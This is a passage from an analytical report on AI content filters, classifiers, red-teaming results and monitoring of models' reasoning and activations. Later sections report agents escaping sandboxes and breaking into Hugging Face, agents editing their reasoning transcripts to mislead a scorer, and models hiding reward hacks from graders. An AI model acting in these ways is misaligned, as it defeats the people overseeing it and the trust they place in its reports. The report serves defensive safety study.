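The guarantee can also fail when the harm is in the content an action delivers. A monitor can exactly enforce "Never email anyone outside the company" because the rule concerns only the action. To enforce "Never email bank details outside the company", it must judge the content of each email before sending it, as a filter would. If the policy on content is undecidable, no monitor can enforce it exactly.

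The office worker would object to the first rule because it would also block the harmless summary that the supplier needs. An operator can often enforce a policy exactly by replacing the intended one with a cruder version that names actions. This trade-off may suit an agent that rarely needs to send email, but not an assistant whose main job is correspondence.

### What length and time limits change

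Real models stop at a maximum length, so they have only finitely many possible outputs. Any finite set of forbidden outputs is decidable, because a program could in principle contain the whole list. Amer and colleagues point out that Theorem 1 therefore does not apply and that an exact filter exists for every length limit.

A list marking every string of a given length as allowed or forbidden would be an exact filter for that length, but it would be too long to write out. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 strings of 100 characters. A shorter program might do the same job, but if the policy is undecidable, there is no general method of finding an exact filter for each length. If there were, anyone could decide the policy by measuring a string's length, building the filter for that length and running it.

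*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that in some settings no filter with a feasible running time can tell a model's harmful outputs from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The paper does not show that this is true of ordinary harmful content.

Time limits on programs have a similar effect. If a program may run for at most an hour, someone can find out whether it deletes any files by running it for an hour in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. The proof again uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, which makes any verdict that arrives before the hour is up wrong. A quick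 checker must therefore make mistakes or give no answer on some programs.

How often this matters depends on who writes the programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found the obstruction to be "adversarial rather than typical". Random programs have little in common with the code that AI models write, so this is only weak evidence about real use. But it fits the proofs, in which the programs that cause trouble are deliberately designed to do so.

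### Why the theorem does not show that filters are useless

Theorem 1 concerns the number of strings a filter misjudges, regardless of how often each one occurs. A filter could judge every output of up to a million characters correctly and block everything longer. For an undecidable policy, it would make infinitely many mistakes, but all of them would be on outputs longer than a million characters, so no user would ever see one.

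Amer and colleagues prove that a filter's average error can be arbitrarily small, even for an undecidable policy. For example, a filter can use a finite set of outputs that covers all but one in a million of those in actual use, passing the permitted outputs in the set and blocking everything else. This filter lets nothing forbidden through, and it blocks a permitted output less than once in a million uses. But somebody has to know which outputs in the set are permitted, and no single procedure can determine that for every set. A buyer therefore can't use the theorem to work out whether a particular filter is wrong once in ten outputs or once in ten million, and can only find out by measuring.

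A small average error is not enough when someone is trying to get past the filter. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound. Let α be the share of uses that come from an adversary, σ the chance that the adversary gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ the least damage such an output does. Then

expected damage per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Suppose that one use in a million is adversarial, that one adversary in ten succeeds, and that each success does at least $1 million of damage. The expected damage is then at least 10 cents per use. The operator's statistics would show one missed output in ten million uses, which looks excellent. The bound does not depend on undecidability and applies equally to a list of banned phrases.

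The average error and the adversary's success rate are therefore separate quantities, and an operator needs to know both. Apple's one-in-a-trillion figure, for example, covered only ordinary use.

### A broader claim from NIST

In June 2026 NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. According to the announcement, whatever rules an AI system has, some prompt will get it to break them. This claim goes well beyond what Amer and colleagues prove, and the argument behind it does not support it.

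In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev proves that for every checker, there is a true statement about a forbidden prompt that the checker can't prove, and concludes that no policy will stop every adversarial prompt.

However, the proof's claim is that every program that outputs the prompt is longer than a certain length. This limits how far the prompt can be compressed, but a filter can block the prompt without that information. For example, a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" forbids infinitely many prompts, as the theorem requires, yet a simple search finds all of them. The proof even uses a procedure that goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which assumes that a program can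 recognise them.

Vassilev also gives a version for models with a limited input length, but it relies on the same kind of statement and has the same gap. The reasoning of Amer and colleagues implies that an exact filter always exists in that case, though perhaps nobody could build it.

NIST recommends that developers keep looking for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails as they find them, and prepare to limit the damage when one gets through. The history of attackers adapting to detectors is reason enough to follow this advice. The stronger claim may lead people to stop looking for cases where exact enforcement is possible, such as a fixed list of actions.

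### Policies written as tolerated error rates

Many policies state that a system must never produce a certain kind of content. Amer and colleagues argue that if a policy defines that content by its meaning or effect, nobody can comply exactly by inspecting outputs. They recommend instead stating a tolerated error rate, and the use and adversary it applies to. The policy should also state which kinds of error it tolerates and who reviews the cases the filter gets wrong. The theorems show that there will be errors, but the people who write the policy have to decide which ones to accept.

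For the office assistant, such a policy might read as follows. In the company's normal email traffic, the filter may block at most one in 500 permitted emails and let through at most one in 100 emails that contain bank details. Of every ten testers who know how the filter works and have a week to defeat it, at most one may succeed. A named manager reviews complaints about blocked emails and can suspend the filter.

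The numbers are invented, but each part of the policy serves a purpose. Without the first condition, the filter could meet the target for bank details by blocking everything. Without a description of the traffic, the supplier could test the filter on unusually easy emails. Without an adversary, the policy would not cover the people most likely to cause harm.

Britain's planned accuracy standard for message scanning would therefore have to specify an adversary as well as the traffic. The EU's temporary law does not even set an accuracy rate.

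Testers can use standard statistics to check the parts of a standard that cover ordinary use. To be 95% confident that a filter misses fewer than one forbidden email in 100, they need to see it catch every one of about 300 examples. Resistance to an adversary is harder to test, because attackers don't behave like a random sample. If ten testers fail, the eleventh may still find a method that works, and everyone can then copy it. A standard can set the adversary's time, knowledge and number of attempts, but passing shows only that the filter withstood those testers, and its rating needs renewing as methods improve.

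Some people will object that no error rate is tolerable for the worst outputs, such as instructions for a biological weapon. An operator can still use a filter that misses nothing, as long as it blocks everything it can't verify. Pérez-Acle describes a workable version for programs. The operator decides which programs the filter has to admit, then looks for a checkable list that includes all of them and nothing forbidden. The filter may block other harmless programs. This could work well for an agent that runs a few kinds of routine script, because the operator can specify in advance what has to get through. It is much less suitable for a general chatbot, whose users may need almost anything.

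### The cost of blocking more

Amer and colleagues argue that a filter that blocks permitted information can itself cause danger. In their hypothetical examples, a medical researcher might not get the hypothesis that leads to a remedy, or a security team might not see the unfamiliar technique that would have exposed a weakness in its own system.

The theorem adds only a little to this argument. It shows that a filter which blocks every output forbidden by an undecidable policy must also block infinitely many permitted ones, but all of those could be worthless. Amer and colleagues also concede that several outputs may serve the same need, so a user who is denied one answer may get another that is just as good. Finding out how much a particular filter hurts its users therefore requires examining what it blocks.

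Users can't see what a filter withholds, so they may agree to filtering in general without being able to judge whether they can do without what it removes. A filter might also block an argument that would reveal a fault in the filtering policy. The lack of criticism in the outputs that pass would then be poor evidence that the policy is good. This concern is stronger for a general source of information than for an assistant that sends invoices.

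Amer and colleagues want operators to give people a way to contest refusals as well as harmful answers, and to give someone the authority to change the policy or suspend the system. They do not think having a person approve each decision is enough. An employee who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day, without the time to read the outputs or the power to reject them, provides very little oversight.

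## Classifiers that AI companies run on prompts and answers

Amer and colleagues want a filtering policy to specify the error rate it allows and the adversary it must withstand. Anthropic has published both kinds of measurement for the classifiers on its Claude models. It counts how often they refuse ordinary users, and it pays outsiders to try to defeat them, which is called red-teaming. The classifiers mainly screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, because someone building a weapon would need many answers.

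### From a written list to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which starts from a "constitution", a list in plain English of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. Without the permitted half, the classifier blocks too many harmless questions.

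A language model that was not trained to refuse then writes prompts and answers for every category on the list. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers add harmless text from contractors and train the classifiers on the whole collection. To change the policy, Anthropic edits the list, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers.

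An AI company can write its own examples of forbidden prompts and answers and measure its classifier's recall, the share of those examples it catches. The result covers only the kinds of example that somebody thought of. Developers of message scanners can't easily do the same, since they can't manufacture abuse images to train on.

The 2025 system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Chatbots show an answer while they are still writing it, so a classifier that ran only at the end would flag harmful text after the user could already see it. After every token (a word or part of a word), Anthropic's answer classifier re-estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

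### How the 2025 version performed

Anthropic first tested a very strict prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for prizes of up to $15,000. An answer qualified if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained qualifying answers to all ten questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to use as a product.

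One report seemed to show a way past the classifier until the researchers traced it to a fault in the surrounding software. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but the software then let up to 128 tokens through to the user.

On a sample of the participants' prompts, 14% of attacks succeeded against a model with safety training alone. Adding a classifier on the prompt cut this to 2%, and adding another on the answer cut it to 0.5%. The answer classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the prompt classifier.

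Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version from a smaller model, with a longer list of permitted content. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

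This version covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same methods to the prototype's broader list, the refusal rate was about 1.74%. A refusal rate therefore depends on how much the policy forbids as well as on the classifier's quality.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack the chemical weapons version for a week. According to Anthropic's account of the demo, 339 people got past at least one of its eight questions, spending roughly 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

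The demo was easier than a real attack because participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, Anthropic could retrain them after each discovery. But 3,700 hours is only about two years of work for one person, so a well-funded group could make a much greater effort.

### Judging the prompt and the answer together

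A classifier that reads only the answer can miss disguised content, because the prompt often contains the information needed to understand it. In the 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier". It checks the prompt first, then keeps checking the answer together with the prompt as the model writes.

They also found that disguise makes the model less capable. On a test of PhD-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 49% under one jailbreak and 32% under another. This only partly reassured the researchers, because the loss varied so much between jailbreaks that attackers could probably find one that weakens the model less.

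The exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced. Most of the later work went into reducing that compute.

### A cheap screen on the model's activations

The researchers' solution was to let a much cheaper detector decide which exchanges the expensive classifier has to read. In the final system this detector is a probe on the activations of the model that is writing the answer. At each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

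z = W·ψ + b

Here ψ is the list of activations from all layers of the network, W is the list of weights and b is a constant. A high z means the exchange looks harmful. The probe only produces a score, whereas some newer tools translate the activations into words.

The probe uses activations that the model already computes, so it adds very little work. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, about 20,000 times as many.

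A single odd word can push up the probe's z, so the researchers averaged it over 16 tokens. The training labels also apply to a whole exchange. Many harmful answers begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would teach the probe to score those beginnings as harmful. The researchers therefore weighted each position in proportion to e^z, so that the positions with the highest z count most. The probe is then not penalised for scoring a harmless opening as harmless. A false alarm with a high z is heavily penalised, which is appropriate because a single flag can block the rest of an answer.

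When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final verdict combines the two scores:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Combining a probe with a text classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two text classifiers, because the probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its final output.

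### How the 2026 designs compare

Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers try to get four systems to answer eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted an attack as high-risk if it got a system to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk findings | Attack queries | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
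|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in the amount of extra computing required. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run the model, down from 23.7%.

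The change of design cut refusals by about a third. When the researchers rebuilt the 2025 design for this comparison, it refused 0.073% of traffic, while the final system refused 0.05%. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop because it compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

The evidence that these classifiers resist jailbreaks is encouraging but rests on few findings. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk weakness and no universal jailbreak. If that system had been no better than the 2025 design, its 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 findings on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 findings in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the 2025 design. Even this comparison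 is rough, because the researchers changed the questions and prizes between rounds.

A prize programme can also miss jailbreaks that other people find. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the version that used a small classifier as its first stage, but experts working outside the programme did, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

### What a refusal rate of 0.05% means for precision

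The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a December 2025 trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's summary describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Because that share includes any correct refusals, the system wrongly refused at most 0.05% of queries in the trial.

Nobody has published the share of exchanges that are really forbidden. Assume that it is one in 100,000 and that the system catches 90% of them. Out of 10 million exchanges, 100 are forbidden and the system refuses 5,000, of which 90 are correct refusals and 4,910 are mistakes. The false positive rate is then about 0.0491%, and the formula from the beginning gives

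precision = 0.9 × 0.00001 / (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.000491 × 0.99999) ≈ 1.8%

That is about 55 wrong refusals for every right one. If one exchange in 10,000 were forbidden, precision would be 18%.

Using two stages greatly improves this result. In the December trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The next table assumes that the probe catches 95 of the 100 forbidden exchanges and that the classifier catches 90 of those 95.

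| | Exchanges | Forbidden | Share forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10,000,000 | 100 | 0.001% |
| Sent on by the probe | 550,000 | 95 | 0.017% |
| Refused | 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% |

If the probe refused every exchange it flagged, about 5,800 refusals would be wrong for every right one. Instead, it sends flagged exchanges to the classifier, which then works on traffic with a base rate 17 times higher, much as a court order raises the base rate by limiting a search to suspects. Like a search limited to suspects, this can miss cases, and the five forbidden exchanges that the probe doesn't flag never reach the classifier. An operator therefore has good reason to set the probe's threshold low and let the classifier clear the exchanges that were wrongly flagged.

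### OpenAI's monitoring for biological risk

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the model OpenAI released in September. In the first stage, fast classifiers, some of which run on activations, check only whether each conversation contains content about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. Any conversation they flag goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to apply OpenAI's policy. It determines which category of threat, if any, the answer falls into and blocks high-risk answers.

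For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers that can pause an answer partway through while the safety reasoner examines the content. If the content is harmless, the answer resumes, so a false alarm causes the user only a short delay.

Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead of topics. Recognising a topic is easier, but a screen for biology sends everything on the subject to the second stage, including students' homework. Such a screen is practical as long as only a small part of the traffic concerns biology.

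SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested the model with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The stricter safeguards also wrongly refused 4.7% of the benign requests, up from 1%. This rate can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.05%, because SecureBio's requests all tested biological safeguards and most of Anthropic's traffic has nothing to do with biology.

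The 17% of harmful requests that got through doesn't show how risky the answers were. When SecureBio tested the earlier model, it noted that answers that aren't refusals can vary a good deal in risk. OpenAI also says it is less concerned about a single answer slipping past one layer, because it expects someone making a weapon to need repeated, tailored help at many steps. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans together to make that help difficult to get. This argument is reasonable for beginners, the people OpenAI has in mind at this level of risk, but weaker for an expert who is missing only one step.

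Like Anthropic, OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will always exist. Four private red-teaming companies tested the new model with more access than ordinary users have, including feedback on which stage had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

### What a wrong refusal costs

In message scanning, a false positive can expose a family's photos to a stranger and put a parent's name in a police file. When a chatbot's classifier wrongly blocks a prompt or answer, the user usually just doesn't get an answer, and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. At a false refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 20 prompts a day would be wrongly refused about once every 100 days.

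This difference justifies a much lower precision for refusals than for police reports. Fifty-five false police reports for every true one would be indefensible, but it may be acceptable to refuse 55 requests unnecessarily in order to withhold one answer that would really have helped someone build a weapon. How worthwhile this is depends on what people would have done with the withheld answers, and many who ask are probably just curious.

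The average also doesn't show which users are wrongly refused. If one user in 100 works in biology and all the wrong refusals fall on that group, its members are refused 5% of the time, or about once a day if they send 20 prompts a day. Real errors are less concentrated, but they do fall more often on scientific questions. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their text classifiers did.

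Consequences are more serious when a company counts flags by account. OpenAI sends accounts that reach risk thresholds to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It may then monitor the account more closely, restrict what it can do, invite the user to apply for special access, or suspend or ban the user. The thresholds differ between products, and OpenAI does not give their values.

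Counting flags per account raises the same independence problem as Apple's one-in-a-trillion calculation, because wrong flags can be concentrated on particular users. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is five flags a month and a user sends 600 prompts. If each prompt had a 0.05% chance of being wrongly flagged, an innocent user would reach the threshold about once in 63,000 months. But a biologist whose prompts trigger the classifier 5% of the time would get about 30 flags a month and almost certainly reach it. A person reviewing the account could see that the work is legitimate, so human review matters more at this stage than for a single refused answer. OpenAI calls enforcement by account a "coarse tool" and acknowledges that its systems may flag some valuable work.

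Looking for patterns over time also requires storing conversations. VKTR reports that Anthropic requires all traffic on its most capable class of models to be kept for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Anthropic says this helps it detect attacks that unfold over several requests and reduce false positives. Users give up some privacy in exchange for fewer wrong refusals.

### The dispute over blocked biology

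In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a far more capable model, with almost all biology blocked, which shows how much over-blocking a company may accept on purpose. When the classifier fires, a less capable model, now Claude Opus 5, answers the request instead.

For biologists this was a serious restriction. It also affected patients who wanted help with their lab results and students learning biology.

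Anthropic conceded at launch that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and would frustrate some users. It defended the decision in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), arguing that the only alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. It also considered the risk unusually high, because Fable 5 can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and misuse could be catastrophic.

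Anthropic also argues that harmful and beneficial biology often look the same. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Better training can't enable a classifier to distinguish between two people who ask the same question for different reasons, because that requires information about who is asking.

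In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions for benign uses and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reports that this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The change mainly helped patients, students and doctors. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that virology and toxicology remained blocked, and that Anthropic agreed the model was not yet usable for professional biology research.

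The 85% reduction came partly from a classifier that better distinguishes benign questions from risky ones and partly from a narrower "safety margin", the very likely benign content that Anthropic deliberately blocks. This margin was very wide at launch, so many of the fallbacks were mistakes from the user's point of view, although the classifier was working as designed. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research content, but "generally" is not a recall figure, and the narrower margin could have let more of this content through.

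After a jailbreak prompted US export controls, Fable 5 returned at the start of July with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it does not indicate how well the classifier would block a new one.

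Anthropic and OpenAI's longer-term answer to over-blocking is to check the user as well as the content. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models describes Fable and Mythos as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use, and Mythos has fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply to use Mythos. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research programme gives vetted organisations some of the riskier answers, but still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous categories.

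Vetting supplies information about intent that the text lacks, and it makes sense to accept more risk from a known laboratory than from an anonymous account. Vetting does little for students, amateurs or researchers without an institution, who remain subject to the safeguards meant for the general public. It also makes a vetted account more valuable to steal, and OpenAI includes compromised accounts of trusted users among the threats it plans for.

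## Reading a model's written reasoning and internal activity

An encoded answer can get past a classifier that reads only the prompt and the answer, but the model had to work out the message before encoding it. If it did so in its written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, a monitor can read the plaintext there. Otherwise, a monitor may still be able to recover some of the message from the model's activations. Like client-side scanning, both methods inspect the content before it is disguised, but they do so on a machine the company controls.

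Written reasoning can also reveal an intention that the action doesn't. Suppose an agent deletes a folder of backups. It may have mistaken them for temporary files or been removing evidence of an earlier mistake, and the command is the same in both cases. Anthropic's alignment researchers point out that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and goes ahead. To tell the two apart, they read the reasoning and check how the behaviour changes in similar runs. They don't rely on the reasoning alone because it doesn't always state what the model thinks (Anthropic, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, 2025).

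In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its monitor for written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor wasn't running. Henry therefore rejects physicist Barak Shoshany's argument that the incident proves monitoring doesn't work. OpenAI's claim is plausible, but the company made it in hindsight, and the claim doesn't cover how many false alarms the monitor would have raised.

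The investigators, from the AI evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. According to Henry, METR found that the agents had looked for ways to edit or delete these transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. The agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out better forgeries. A company that wants to use written reasoning as evidence should therefore store it where the agent can't change it.

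### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Editing the record is a crude way for reasoning to become unreliable. Training can have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in high-scoring attempts. Sometimes the model finds a reward hack, a shortcut that scores well without doing the task properly, such as a program that passes its tests by printing the expected answers instead of calculating them. Developers can deduct points for reward hacks. If the grader looks only at the program, the model can avoid the penalty by doing honest work or by writing a hack that is harder to spot. It can also do so by no longer mentioning the hack in its reasoning if the grader reads that too.

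Suppose a passing program scores 1, a hack that the grader notices scores 0, and honest attempts pass 60% of the time, for an average score of 0.6. A hack always scores 0 if the reasoning mentions it. If the reasoning leaves it out, the hack scores 1 unless the grader spots it in the program. These silent hacks score higher on average than honest work if the grader misses more than 60% of them. The penalty therefore improves behaviour only if the grader is fairly good at finding hacks without the reasoning.

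*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main passage from that report. The run was small and not part of any production model.

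| What Google measured | Change during training | What the percentage refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related words | Down 61% | Their frequency at the start |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% | Their frequency at the start |
| Silent hacks | From 11.2% to 36.4% | All hacks at that point in training |

The 61% fall is in the number of words, and the number of hacks that the model openly discussed probably fell much less. Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start and hacks became 26% more common, in line with the features in the solutions.

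| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Silent | 112 | 459 |

On these assumptions, openly discussed hacks fell by only about 10%, while silent ones quadrupled. The model may have discussed its hacks more briefly or in words that Google wasn't counting. It may also have stopped using hacking-related words in attempts that contained no hack. The features in the solutions are a rough guide to the number of hacks, so the real figures could differ somewhat.

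### Why fewer alarms can accompany more hacks

Take a monitor that catches every hack mentioned in the reasoning and nothing else. Leaving false alarms aside,

alarms = hacks × share of hacks mentioned

In the example, alarms fall from 888 to 801 despite 260 more hacks, because the monitor's recall drops from 89% to 64%. A cruder monitor that counted hacking-related words would have suggested a 61% improvement.

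A fall in alarms can come from either term on the right, so someone who sees only the alarms can't tell whether the model is behaving better or mentioning less of its misbehaviour. Meta's count of abuse material in the EU was ambiguous in the same way, because it fell while Meta was encrypting more of its users' messages. To separate the two explanations, a developer needs another measure of misbehaviour, preferably one that training hasn't rewarded or penalised.

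Google could look for signs of hacking in the solutions themselves, but all the figures leave out any hack that shows in neither the reasoning nor the solution. The true share of silent hacks at the end of training could therefore be higher than 36.4%.

In a comparable run, after Google had stopped the grader from seeing the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of training as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the fall in the first run, although two runs are a small sample. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, had similarly found that a model penalised for writing about cheating often kept cheating without writing about it.

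Models may learn to leave misbehaviour out of their reasoning even when the grader never sees that reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on early experiments, describes models that were penalised only for their final output. When they were penalised for mentioning there that they had cheated, they stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too. This problem would be harder to avoid, because developers can't stop penalising bad outputs. However, the experiments used toy environments, and Google's second run suggests that the effect may be small in more realistic training, provided that the penalty on solutions was still in force in that run.

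### Translating activations into text

A model can't hide something from an activation monitor just by leaving it out of its reasoning. The probes in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards already use activations, but a probe only scores a category chosen in advance. Investigators often don't know what they are looking for, so a description of the activations in words would help them more.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool from Anthropic that writes such descriptions. The tool consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under inspection.

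1. The inspected model reads or writes some text. At one position in the text, the tool records the activations as a long list of numbers, h.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives h and writes a description of it in English.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a new list of numbers, h′, which should be as close to h as possible.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts both copies to make h′ more like h.

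The measure of distance is

distance = 1 − cos(h, h′)

The cosine is 1 if the two lists, treated as arrows in a space with many dimensions, point in the same direction, and 0 if they are at right angles. The reconstructor gets information about h only from the description, so a description that contains more of the right information should lead to a smaller distance.

Nobody knows what the activations mean, but the training doesn't need anyone to label them. It also doesn't reward descriptions for being true, so a false statement isn't penalised if h′ is still close to h. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on evidence from outside the training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating some situations as tests without writing that it was. The researchers then looked for confirmation with independent methods,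 such as other ways of analysing the activations and changes to the prompt.

Changing the prompt is a useful check on a description because it tests a prediction. If a description attributes an agent's caution to a belief that it is being tested, removing the signs of a test should make the agent less cautious. If the agent is just as cautious, the description was probably wrong or irrelevant. This check takes time, so it suits investigations better than monitors that must decide within seconds.

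### How often the descriptions are right

A description can let the reconstructor rebuild the activations well even when most of its details are wrong, so reconstruction quality is an unreliable quick check. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that this check misses most individual errors. Replacing a claim in the description with a false alternative often left the rebuilt activations unchanged. On one publicly released tool, as few as about 2% of the specific claims affected the reconstruction.

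*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured accuracy more directly on a released tool. The experiment used 40 conversations and treated the tool's own description of each as true. The reconstructor was used in place of a human monitor to pick which of two descriptions fitted the activations better. It picked the true description over one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons, but only 60.2% of the time when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false.

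Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and with 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, the result could easily be chance. The test also favored the tool, because the reconstructor's choices could be compared with the real activations, which a human monitor never sees. All the false claims concerned facts that anyone could check in the conversation. Denamganaï did not test claims about a model's plans or intentions, which monitors need most and which are hard to verify.

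A single false claim in a description is the error that matters for monitoring. Suppose an agent is about to delete a company's old backups. A description that correctly mentions backups and deletion adds little to what the command already shows. The monitor needs to know whether the agent thinks it has permission, but two descriptions that differ only on this point may be equally good for rebuilding the activations.

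The errors may arise because the two copies develop a private code, in which wrong words still carry the right information from one to the other. Dingeto consistently found such codes in experiments on artificial data. Denamganaï tested the released tool for a private code by having an unrelated model reword the descriptions without changing their meaning. The rewording barely affected the reconstruction, which suggests that the tool was using ordinary English. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) lists other possible causes, including that the verbalizer, as a language model, tends to add plausible-sounding details.

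Researchers can also test these tools on models with a known secret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models trained to hint at a word, such as "moon", without writing it. The descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The word never appeared in the model's text, so the tool can't have copied it from there, which is a common suspicion about such methods. It might still have guessed some words from the hints.

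A hit rate of 14% can be useful because a monitor can read many positions. If each position gave an independent 14% chance of naming the secret, 20 positions would reveal it at least once about 95% of the time. But under the same assumption, a tool that wrongly mentioned sabotage at 1% of positions would do so at least once in 18% of harmless 20-position passages, and in nearly all harmless transcripts with a thousand positions. An operator would have to require several mentions before raising an alarm, which would lower recall.

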